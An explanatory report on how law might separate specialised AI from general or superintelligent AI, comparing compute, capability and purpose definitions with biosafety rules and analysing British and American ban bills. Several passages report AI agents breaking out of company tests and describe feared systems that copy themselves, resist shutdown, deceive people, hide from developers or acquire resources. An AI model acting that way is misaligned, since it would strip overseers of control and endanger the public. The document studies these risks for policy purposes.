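# Whether law can separate beneficial narrow AI from dangerous general AI

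## Narrow AI, general AI and three ways to write a legal definition

For most of its history, artificial intelligence (AI) meant programs that did one job, such as filtering spam or recognising handwriting. General-purpose models, which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, can write, translate and program without any change to the underlying software. Some campaigners and legislators want to ban or tightly restrict the most powerful of these models but leave specialised systems alone, so that doctors and scientists can keep using them. They need a legal definition that separates the two correctly, even as developers change what they build.

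Suppose a legislature wants to restrict frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but keep a protein-structure predictor legal. The predictor uses a protein's sequence of building blocks to predict the shape it folds into, which is useful to people who design drugs. The obvious words for the statute, "narrow" and "general", don't clearly separate the two, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, among its examples of general-purpose AI.

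### How developers build each kind

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, separate narrow from general AI by how developers build it. The developer of a narrow (in their term, "task-specific") system starts with a task and a set of examples that pair each input with the right answer, such as past loan applications with a record of who repaid. Supervised learning then adjusts the system until it reproduces those answers, in the hope that it will also be right about new applicants. Testing is simple because the developer can hold back some examples and count the system's errors on them.

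A general-purpose model starts without a task of that sort. For a language model, the developer takes an enormous body of text, hides words at random and trains the model to fill in the blanks. This is called self-supervision because the correct answers are the hidden words themselves. A model that gets good at this has formed an internal representation of how words relate to one another, which is also useful for many tasks nobody trained it to do.

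Developers then adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data (radiological images, for instance), or by rewarding it for good outputs and penalising it for bad ones. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with the first stage running for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning costs far less, and an outsider can do it. Wang and colleagues point out that someone can fine-tune a model without knowing how the original developer built it, and without the developer knowing what the result is for. They still count a general model as general after it is fine-tuned for a single prediction task.

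A hospital that fine-tunes a general model to read scans has a product with one use, but the underlying model may still be able to do much else. Drafters therefore have to decide whether they are regulating the model or the product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found no clear, consistent definition of "AI model" or "AI system". It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. Under these definitions, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

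Because the first training stage is expensive, legislators can define the models they want to regulate by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A threshold often cited for frontier models is 10^26 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023 set a much lower one, 10^23, for reporting models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) recount in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*; the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Compute thresholds are appealing because a developer can estimate compute before training begins. But compute measures the resources used in training, while the law is meant to regulate what the trained model can do. Wang and colleagues note that some systems now reach state-of-the-art results with far less compute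 than their predecessors. Compute also doesn't measure generality, since a developer can use a great deal of it to train a model that handles only genomes. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds of this kind "often imperfect but necessary", and want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the figure.

### Generality comes in degrees

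Wang and colleagues admit that some systems are hard to classify as narrow or general under their definition. BERT, a language model from Google, learned by self-supervision but does not produce fluent new text. Other developers use self-supervision to build a system for only one task. AlphaFold 3 is hard to classify for a different reason. It learned largely from protein sequences paired with structures that experimenters had already determined, which looks like supervised learning for a set task. Bengio and colleagues instead classify it by what people can do with it. A model trained to predict protein structure can also help to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design certain peptides, and they consider that enough variety to make it general. AlphaFold 3, which the legislature in the example wanted to protect, therefore seems narrow if judged by its training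 and general if judged by its range of uses.

Counting tasks is hard because someone has to decide what counts as one task. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word", and the broader the description, the more general the system appears. The paper also discusses a leaked document that showed OpenAI and Microsoft treating an AI system as "general" once it earned hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. By that measure, the paper notes, BlackRock's trading software would be more general than a language model. The paper instead counts the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, but concedes that this is not fully rigorous either. If a statute used this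 definition, a company could make a model with trillions of parameters count as "specialised" by giving customers a single button.

Another approach is to measure generality directly. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, a proposal for applying the European Union's AI Act, tests a model in four areas of cognition, including abstraction and quantitative reasoning, and combines the results into a single score. A score reflects the fact that generality is a matter of degree, but somebody has to choose the cut-off.

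A model can be general-purpose without being powerful. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier AI as the subset of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art, so a model can do a wide range of things and do most of them badly. A ban on "general-purpose" models would therefore cover a lot of cheap, mediocre software. If the ban covered only "frontier" models, the set of banned models would change every year. Narrow systems can also do harm, as with the self-driving car, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives as its example of a narrow system.

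### Lists, capabilities and purposes

Regulators of dangerous biology and chemistry have met the same drafting problem, and their answers fall into three kinds. The easiest way to see the difference is to apply all three to the same facts. Imagine a university laboratory that studies an animal virus in the hope of making a vaccine, and a company that sells a general-purpose model as an assistant for scientists. Here are three invented laws:

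1. *By list.* "No one may hold virus A or virus B, or operate model X or model Y, without a licence."
2. *By capability.* "No one may, without a licence, do work likely to make a virus spread more easily between people, or operate a model able to give an untrained person substantial help in making a weapon."
3. *By purpose.* "No one may hold a virus, or operate a model, except for peaceful purposes."

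Under the list, the need for a licence depends only on the name of the virus or model, so anyone can check compliance in a minute. The laboratory needs no licence if its virus is a close relative of virus A but not virus A itself. The company needs a licence for model X today, but perhaps not for the successor, Z, that it ships next spring.

The capability law doesn't depend on names, so it covers both the relative of virus A and model Z. But it requires prediction. The laboratory must forecast what an experiment will produce before running it, and the company must test its model and hope that the tests reveal everything the model can do. Rules about the possible outcomes of research are capability laws.

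Under the purpose law, both the laboratory and the company may continue, since vaccine work and helping scientists are peaceful. If a new director took over the laboratory with plans that were not peaceful, its work would become illegal even though the contents of its freezer had not changed. The company has the further difficulty that it cannot see its customers' purposes.

Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) similarly sorts definitions of AI by how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. He recommends combining these criteria, such as in a regulation covering facial recognition (a use) for law enforcement, built with supervised learning (a method). Biological rules have combined criteria too. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a 2012 US policy on dual-use research (research done for good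 ends whose results could also cause serious harm) singled out projects that involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could be expected to produce one of seven effects. Schuett doubts that anyone can define generality precisely enough for a statute, and suggests that lawmakers instead define capabilities that might lead to it, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly.

### Four tests for a definition

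Critics generally complain that AI definitions are either so narrow that people evade them or so broad that they cover ordinary software, according to a handbook for legislative drafters from the policy group Aspen Digital. Four questions make this complaint more precise.

A rule has a loophole if it misses dangerous cases. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* recounts that the Soviet Union then developed a system to send nuclear weapons through space on a path that was not technically an orbit. Loopholes also change behaviour. Wang and colleagues write that after European law targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to creating commercially useful new traits by inducing mutations with chemicals or radiation, which the law did not target.

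A definition drifts when its coverage changes over time. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", defined by a threshold of operations per second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the threshold, so officials had to revise it six times within a decade. The meanings of words drift too. Schuett quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy: "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

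A legal definition overreaches when it covers harmless cases. For example, a compute threshold meant for frontier models could also cover a climate model that needs as much computation.

Schuett asks that a definition be precise and practicable, and the LawAI review adds that regulators should ideally be able to tell whether a model falls under it before release, or even before development. This matters more here than in most areas of law, because a definition that identifies a dangerous model only by the damage it has done can be used to award compensation but not to enforce a ban.

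Improving a definition on one test can weaken it on another. Broader wording closes loopholes but makes overreach more likely, while a fixed numerical threshold is easy to apply in advance but becomes outdated as the technology changes.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers know this tension as the choice between rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards, when they judge what somebody did. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards take more work to follow and apply, since each driver and each judge has to work out what "reasonable" means. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily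 find out what it requires.

"Models trained with more than 10^26 operations need a licence" is a rule. An engineer can apply it from the training plan, but it will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. "Models that pose an unreasonable risk need a licence" is a standard. It will go out of date more slowly, but a company may learn that it needed a licence only when a court says so, perhaps long after release, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic. For this reason, Wang and colleagues accept technical rules for some catastrophic risks, even though they generally prefer to regulate uses rather than models.

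The law also limits how vague a statute can be. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute is void if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning", and EU law has a comparable principle of legal certainty. Legislatures have traditionally written a loose definition and left an expert agency to fill in the details and keep them current. Aspen Digital points to a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, that has made this harder in the United States. It ended the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so American drafters now have to get more of the definition right in the text.

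### Why biosafety is the comparison, and where it fails

Biology is a closer analogy than nuclear weapons for the problem of defining dangerous AI, although *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and a large industrial base, whereas an accident or misuse at a single biological laboratory can affect everyone. Knowledge that helps to make a vaccine can also help someone do harm, and *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* observes that it is hard to know how a malicious person might use a finding without knowing that person's mind and plans. The science also moves quickly enough to make legal definitions outdated. Pannu and colleagues, who call dual-use research a "ready parallel" for AI, note that experts have recognised the shortcomings of pathogen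 lists for more than a decade, partly because biotechnologists increasingly work with parts of organisms rather than whole ones.

One weakness of the comparison is that pathogens are physical. Someone with a dangerous idea still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and regulators can control access to those even when their definition of dangerous knowledge has gaps. Training an AI model offers a similar point of control because the developer needs a vast number of chips, which is a large part of why compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers. Regulators have much less to control once a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the same contrast with nuclear technology, because models spread cheaply after release.

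The other weak point is that a listed model may not stay the same. Viruses mutate and researchers alter them, but a named virus mostly stays recognisable, so its entry on a list refers to the same thing for years. Models change whenever someone fine-tunes them. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined how to tell when an altered model has become a new one. An assessor could compare the two models' behaviour directly, or use a proxy such as the compute or data that went into the alteration, but they found it difficult to set a threshold for either method. Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student can gain much of the teacher's ability without containing a copy of it. A law that named only the teacher would not cover the student.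 Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning a student this way reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting its original training.

These differences make the biological record more useful as a warning than as an example to copy. If a kind of definition has failed to keep up with pathogens, it will probably do worse with software that anyone can alter in an afternoon. A definition that has worked for pathogens is a less reliable guide, because its success may have depended on physical controls that don't apply to a published AI model.

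## The case for banning superintelligence while sparing specialised AI

Campaigners for a ban want to stop companies from building superintelligence, but not AI in general. Superintelligence broadly means AI that exceeds human ability across most domains, though each bill defines it differently. ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, says in its *Campaign Statement* that specialised AIs, such as those used in science and medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public services", whereas superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".

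Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British bill, drew the same contrast when he introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. He called AI "the crucial technology of the 21st century" and promised vast benefits for medicine, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report from Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service. He argued that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool, because it could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command".

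The military comparison is easier to accept than a prediction of extinction. No government would let a foreign army camp on its territory while it waited to find out whether the army was friendly. If a company builds a system that could defeat the police and the armed forces, everyone's safety depends on the system's goals. Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that this undermines the British government's policy of "AI sovereignty", because a country can hardly be sovereign over AI that no human controls. It adds that the government's AI Security Institute can't ensure such control because it tests companies' models only on a voluntary basis.

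In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar argue more from the companies' own promises. In a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they point out that Meta and OpenAI promised to halt development of a system they couldn't make safe, and that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause or delay if its safeguards fell behind. The sponsors think none of the three has done much to keep these promises, even after AI agents broke out of several companies' tests in 2026. Casar also complains in the release that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

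On this view, a ban would sacrifice very few of AI's benefits, because the new drugs and better scans would come from systems it didn't cover. This is the most important step in the argument and the one the campaign material supports least. ControlAI's statement gives no evidence that specialised systems could supply most of the benefits people expect from AI, and much of what people use AI for today, from programming to drafting letters, depends on general-purpose models.

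Support for the statement is also weaker evidence of support for a ban than it looks, because the statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which a licensing scheme would satisfy. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians behind that call. A smaller group of just over 70 later signed a letter supporting his bill.

### Where campaigners draw the line

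In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. The prohibition would cover AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that could do most office work as well as a competent professional would fall well short of that threshold.

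In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, argues that an AI system is dangerous when it is strong in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence, because it could then do what a person does without needing the person. A system that is strong in only one or two of them can be very useful and still leave people in charge. For example, a protein-structure predictor is excellent at its task but doesn't pursue goals, and a self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive.

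This would spare much more than specialised AI. A general-purpose assistant that waits for instructions lacks autonomy, so it could stay legal however much it knew. But regulators have no agreed way to measure the three properties, so Aguirre also proposes caps on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods, relies more heavily on compute. Under its 2025 draft treaty, states would prohibit training above a limit well below what frontier models use, and would monitor large collections of AI chips. They would also restrict research into more efficient training, because it would let developers build more capable models within the limit. Compute doesn't measure generality, so training a very large model of the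 human genome would require an exception, and the drafters would still have to define a specialised system in order to write one.

### The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The British bill uses another definition of superintelligence. ControlAI wrote the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The clauses discussed here come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The version that Sobel introduced in September may differ in places, but Out-Law quotes its central definition, which matches the draft except that it says "capability" instead of "capabilities".

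Under clause 3, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police).

Neither intelligence nor generality appears in this definition. A system that did nothing except disable military communications might be superintelligent under clause 3. A model with a perfect command of every science would not be if it had no means of overcoming the authorities. The verbs also set very different thresholds. Few systems could neutralise the army, but many ordinary criminals circumvent the police, so a court would have to rely on the words "serious damage" to keep the definition from covering too much.

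Most of the bill deals with precursors, meaning steps towards superintelligence. Clause 4 covers resources, and ministers would have to name computing power as one. Large suppliers of AI chips or cloud computing would then keep a register of their customers, how much each one received and, as far as they knew, what for. Clause 5 covers skills, of which the draft names four:

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
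- manipulating or deceiving people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm
- obtaining or controlling enough money, credit or revenue to buy services, staff or other resources
- designing, making, modifying or procuring high-risk technologies, such as biological, chemical or nuclear weapons

Clause 6 covers what the draft calls "accelerants", which are research objectives that would make superintelligence much more likely. The only one it names is automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of building better AI.

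Clause 7 makes it a crime to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Facilitation includes work designed to produce a "material improvement" in any of the four skills, so an engineer could commit the most serious offence in the bill without coming close to building a superintelligent system. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and on conviction the court must order it to forfeit the model, usually for destruction.

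The draft uses all three kinds of legal definition. Clause 3 defines the banned system by capability. The four precursor skills are also capabilities, but together they form a list, and lists tend to leave things out. If a model became extremely good at hiding from its developers, that ability would not count as a precursor skill until ministers added it with Parliament's approval. Clause 6 uses purpose, since it covers the objective of automating AI research, whether or not a laboratory achieves it.

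Purpose can only count against a defendant, though. The university laboratory in the earlier example could keep working under the invented purpose law because it wanted to make a vaccine. But under clause 7(3), someone charged with intentionally developing superintelligence cannot use as a defence that they meant to produce "benefits of any kind", followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as a sideline to other research. ControlAI's drafting is understandable, because every leading AI company says its aims are beneficial, and an exception for good intentions would exempt them all.

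### Why autonomy matters more than generality

The descriptions of all four precursor skills include the word "independently". A system has a skill independently if it can exercise it when human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", is limited to supplying resources or following the system's directions, or is otherwise too slight to amount to meaningful control over the steps that matter.

Suppose a general-purpose model can explain in detail how to break into a company's network, but a person has to choose the target, decide each step and carry it out. The model lacks the first precursor skill. If a developer connects it to software tools and it can then do the whole job alone, it has the skill, because it has become more autonomous even though its general knowledge is the same.

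An automated trading program does only one job, and nobody would call it general. But it controls financial assets without asking a person to approve each trade, and a good one presumably earns enough to buy services and hire staff. Under a literal reading of clause 5, it therefore has the third skill, and an engineer who makes it materially better is facilitating superintelligence. The firm could argue that the people who set the program's strategy and limits keep meaningful control over it, and a court might well agree. It could also argue that clause 5 covers only capabilities in which progress indicates "proximity" to superintelligence. But because its staff could face life sentences, the firm would want more certainty than these arguments provide before letting them do the work.

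The fourth skill has a similar problem. Its examples of high-risk technologies include vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm", which describes almost any vehicle, so the draft treats some harmless narrow systems as worrying because they act alone. It also leaves out some harmful systems because they don't act alone. For example, a specialised model that helps a weapons scientist who directs every step does not have the skill, however dangerous the result.

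According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier amendment of Sobel's defined superintelligence in similar terms, as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Both texts keep autonomy from Aguirre's three properties, but drop generality and replace intelligence with the power to do damage.

Clause 6 has a separate, weaker test of autonomy than clause 5. An AI system does research with "material autonomy" if it determines or influences objectives, designs or methods that no person has specified or approved before each material stage. Clause 5 disregards merely nominal human involvement, but clause 6 has no such wording. A company could let AI run a research programme and have an employee click "approve" before each stage. A judge might reject this as a sham, but the text would support the company.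 The clause could also cover some narrow systems, because its examples of AI research include designing and optimising specialised chips. A program that only laid out circuits for AI chips might count if it worked without enough human approval.

The draft does not exempt specialised AI. Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, which covers a protein-structure predictor and arguably a spam filter. Developers of such systems would be protected only indirectly. Clause 13 requires ministers to prescribe precautions for AI developers, such as filtering training data, but the burden must be proportionate to the risk that a developer's work will improve a precursor skill. Ministers must also explain to Parliament why the precautions are no more restrictive than necessary, and review that explanation at least every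 six months. A hospital that trained a model to read scans should therefore have to take few precautions.

Another part of clause 13 could limit that protection. It requires the precautions to also cover capabilities that are not precursor skills but could produce "transferable gains" in them. If training a model to write software also makes it better at hacking, the rules could apply to many ordinary software assistants. The reach of the whole regime therefore depends on how much skills transfer between tasks, which the draft leaves ministers to work out.

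### The Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September, as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules.

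*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, counts a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two tests. The first covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

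The press release of 3 September has a different threshold, AI that would "surpass human intelligence". The choice between "match" and "surpass" determines what kind of technology the law would ban. Most researchers would call a model that equals people across a broad range of tasks artificial general intelligence, and today's best models have arguably reached that level. A model that surpasses people across the same range is closer to what campaigners usually mean by superintelligence. It is also unclear which humans set the standard, which matters because matching an average adult at tax law is much easier than matching a tax lawyer.

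The words about easy modification address a loophole created by fine-tuning. Without them, a company could train a model with superhuman abilities, switch some of them off and sell the result. But the words also make a model's legal status depend partly on whether someone else could easily modify it. A developer would have to anticipate how its customers might do so, including with techniques invented after the model was trained.

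The two documents also treat dangerous abilities differently. The press release lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban, but the summary lists subverting shutdown among the "dangerous capabilities" whose removal the new agency would supervise. A company might lose such a model under the press release's description, but be able to repair and keep it under the summary's.

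The human-level test depends on generality, so the American and British texts treat some important cases differently, though supporters call both bans on superintelligence. This table shows how the wording of the May draft and of the American summary applies to four imaginary systems.

| System | UK draft | US summary |
|---|---|---|
| A protein-structure predictor | Not banned; has none of the four precursor skills | Not banned; too narrow for the human-level test |
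| A general-purpose adviser that matches human experts in most fields but cannot act on its own | Probably not banned | Banned under the human-level test |
| A specialised program that can disable a country's defences on its own | Banned if it can cause serious damage to UK security | Possibly banned under the disempowerment test |
| An automated trading program | Not banned, but may have a precursor skill | Not banned |

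The American summary contains no exemption for specialised or medical AI. Narrow systems don't meet the human-level test because they don't work across a broad range of tasks, and this probably protects them better than anything in the British draft. The pause is more of a worry for their developers, because neither the summary nor the press release defines "advanced" AI. The developer of an unusually large biological model might have to stop work while the government set up a department. The penalties, up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies, would discourage developers from guessing whether the pause applied to them.

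### Whether a ban would come too late

A ban that applies only once an AI system has caused a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. A statute prohibiting "AI that causes human extinction", for example, could never be enforced, because no one would be alive to enforce it. The two bills are better designed, because they define banned systems by what they *can* do rather than what they have done. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that a system could defeat the armed forces or disempower humanity, and the most convincing evidence would be the system actually doing so, which the law is meant to prevent.

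Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium without having to predict what its owner will do with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough to make a bomb. Similarly, a law on AI should control measurable steps towards a dangerous system, and define its limits precisely enough that companies can't argue the limits don't apply to them.

Companies would certainly try to get around a ban on superintelligence. Corporate lawyers are good at finding lawful ways to do what a law was meant to prevent, as with tax avoidance. A tax system can survive even if large companies avoid much of what they were supposed to pay, but a ban that worked four times out of five would be a failure if the campaigners are right about the danger. Fines don't help much if a company can treat them as a cost of doing business.

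ControlAI's precursor clauses are meant to apply earlier. Suppose a company finds, halfway through training a model, that it has become much better at breaking into computer systems without help. Clause 3 does not apply, because the model is nowhere near able to defeat the state. But if the company designed the training to produce that improvement, it has already committed an offence under clause 7. If it didn't, prosecutors could still allege recklessness, and clause 8 presumes that there was a substantial risk once a precursor skill has materially improved. Failing to take the required precautions is a separate offence under clause 13. Under clause 29, the Home Secretary could also order the company to stop for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule, provided the skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security.

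The precursor clauses answer the objection about timing. They also make it harder for a company to treat the penalties as a business expense, because its executives could go to prison and it could lose its model.

They set no threshold as precise as eight kilograms of plutonium. An improvement is "material" if an expert in testing AI would consider it a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. Ministers may set numerical thresholds, but a court would treat them as evidence, not as conclusive proof. In Kaplow's terms, this is a standard, which the expert applies after the engineers have done the work.

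The test also measures how much a model's skill increases, not how skilled the model is. A start-up whose weak model went from very bad at hacking to bad could have made a meaningful increase. A leading laboratory could improve a very dangerous model in many small steps and argue that no single step was meaningful. An expert might add the steps together, but the definition doesn't require it. A fixed limit on a system's skill would deal with both cases, provided someone could measure that skill reliably.

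One argument for leaving the line between banned and permitted AI vague is that companies find it harder to plan around a line they can't locate. British tax law, for example, has had a general anti-abuse rule since 2013 that lets officials cancel the benefit of an abusive scheme even if it complies with the letter of the law. If the danger is comparable to that of a nuclear weapon, campaigners can reasonably say that companies should stay well away from the line.

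The draft would burden people whose useful work is close to what it bans. A company might train a specialised model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. This is one of the more obviously beneficial uses of narrow AI. But the company would be improving the model's ability to gain unauthorised access, and clause 7(3) would prevent it from using its good intentions as a defence. The draft is softer on individuals, who have a defence if they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Ministers would also have to set up a scheme for people to report accidental breaches without fear of prosecution. Neither provision would help a security engineer who knowingly set out to improve a model's ability to break into networks.

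The American documents are harder to test in this way. A ban on systems that match human performance can take effect before a disaster, because an agency can compare a model's performance with people's before the model has overthrown a government. The pause would take effect even earlier. But the human-level test applies early only because it covers systems that might never threaten anyone, and the disempowerment test on its own raises the same problem of proof as clause 3.

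### How governments have responded

The British government refused to support Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short slot to argue for a new law. Such bills usually have little chance without government backing, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

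The letter supporting the bill came three days later. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that its signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and represented the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. They asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Later that month, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and another of ControlAI's supporters, was preparing to lead a separate Commons debate.

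By the end of November Burnham had adopted much of the campaigners' language, though he did not propose a ban. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants G20 countries to agree on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine".

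Andy Burnham's remarks to a parliamentary committee on 30 November show that he has moved close to the campaigners' diagnosis. He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). ControlAI's draft would make much of that work a crime, because clause 14 prohibits the automated AI research described in clause 6. Burnham would instead have developers disclose what they know and let outside experts check their work, possibly from inside the laboratories.

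Out-Law judged in September that the American bill was unlikely to win support because it conflicted with the pro-AI policy of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing. Its sponsors will still have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, and it would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

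A Democratic majority might not support a ban, either. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get, although Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill may get some support on the right, where Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, has joined Sanders in opposing data centres. But some critics of the industry regard warnings of doom as another form of AI hype and want lawmakers to focus instead on AI's more ordinary effects on people.

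## Lists of named pathogens, chemicals and techniques

The best argument for a list-based definition is that people can tell whether the law applies to them. A microbiologist knows whether the freezer contains Ebola virus, whereas an engineer under ControlAI's draft bill would have to guess whether an expert might later call an improvement in a model's skills "meaningful". People who work on anything unlisted can ignore the law. Prosecution is also easier, because the state only has to prove that someone knowingly had a listed item without permission, not what they planned to do with it.

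Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail order in 1995, when the United States had no list of restricted pathogens. Having the bacteria was not a federal crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misleading the supplier, and he got probation. The following year Congress ordered the government to draw up a list.

### How the US select agent list works

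The list covers "select agents", which are germs and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. At first the law regulated only transfers between laboratories. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required anyone who held a listed agent to register, and told the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to make a separate list of threats to animals and plants. USDA published its first lists in August 2002, and the law gave anyone already holding a listed agent 60 days to notify the department.

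Before adding an agent to the list, the U.S. health secretary must consider its effect on human health, how contagious it is, how it reaches people and whether drugs and vaccines work against it (*42 U.S.C. § 262a*). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the human-health side of the programme, also considers how hard it would be to decontaminate a place and how heavily an outbreak would burden hospitals, according to its *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2020).

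These are all judgements about capability. Unlike under a capability-based law, experts make them once, before anyone acts, and publish the results as a list of names. A laboratory doesn't have to repeat the assessment or worry that a court will disagree with it.

A laboratory must register before it can hold a listed agent. It appoints an official responsible for compliance, writes security and safety plans, and accepts inspections. The FBI checks each person who will have access. The laboratory also needs approval before it sends the agent to anyone else. The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review* reported that about 12,000 people at about 400 facilities had clearance to study the 82 agents then listed.

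Officials can also exclude harmless versions, such as a weakened strain of a listed germ or an inactive form of a listed toxin, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's current list, *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025). Vaccine researchers often need weakened strains.

The law requires the two departments to review and republish their lists at least every two years, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins* explains. The departments remove agents as well as add them. By January 2019 the total had fallen to 67, according to the Division of Select Agents and Toxins' *What is a Select Agent?*, an archived CDC page.

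But the reviews have been slow. The coronavirus that causes SARS spread around the world in 2003, and the CDC did not list it until October 2012, in a final rule that also created a "Tier 1" of agents needing stricter security (CDC, 2012). The review that ended in January 2017 made no changes to the CDC's list. The next review began with a notice in March 2020 and led to proposals nearly four years later, in January 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The final rule updating the list took effect on 16 January 2025.

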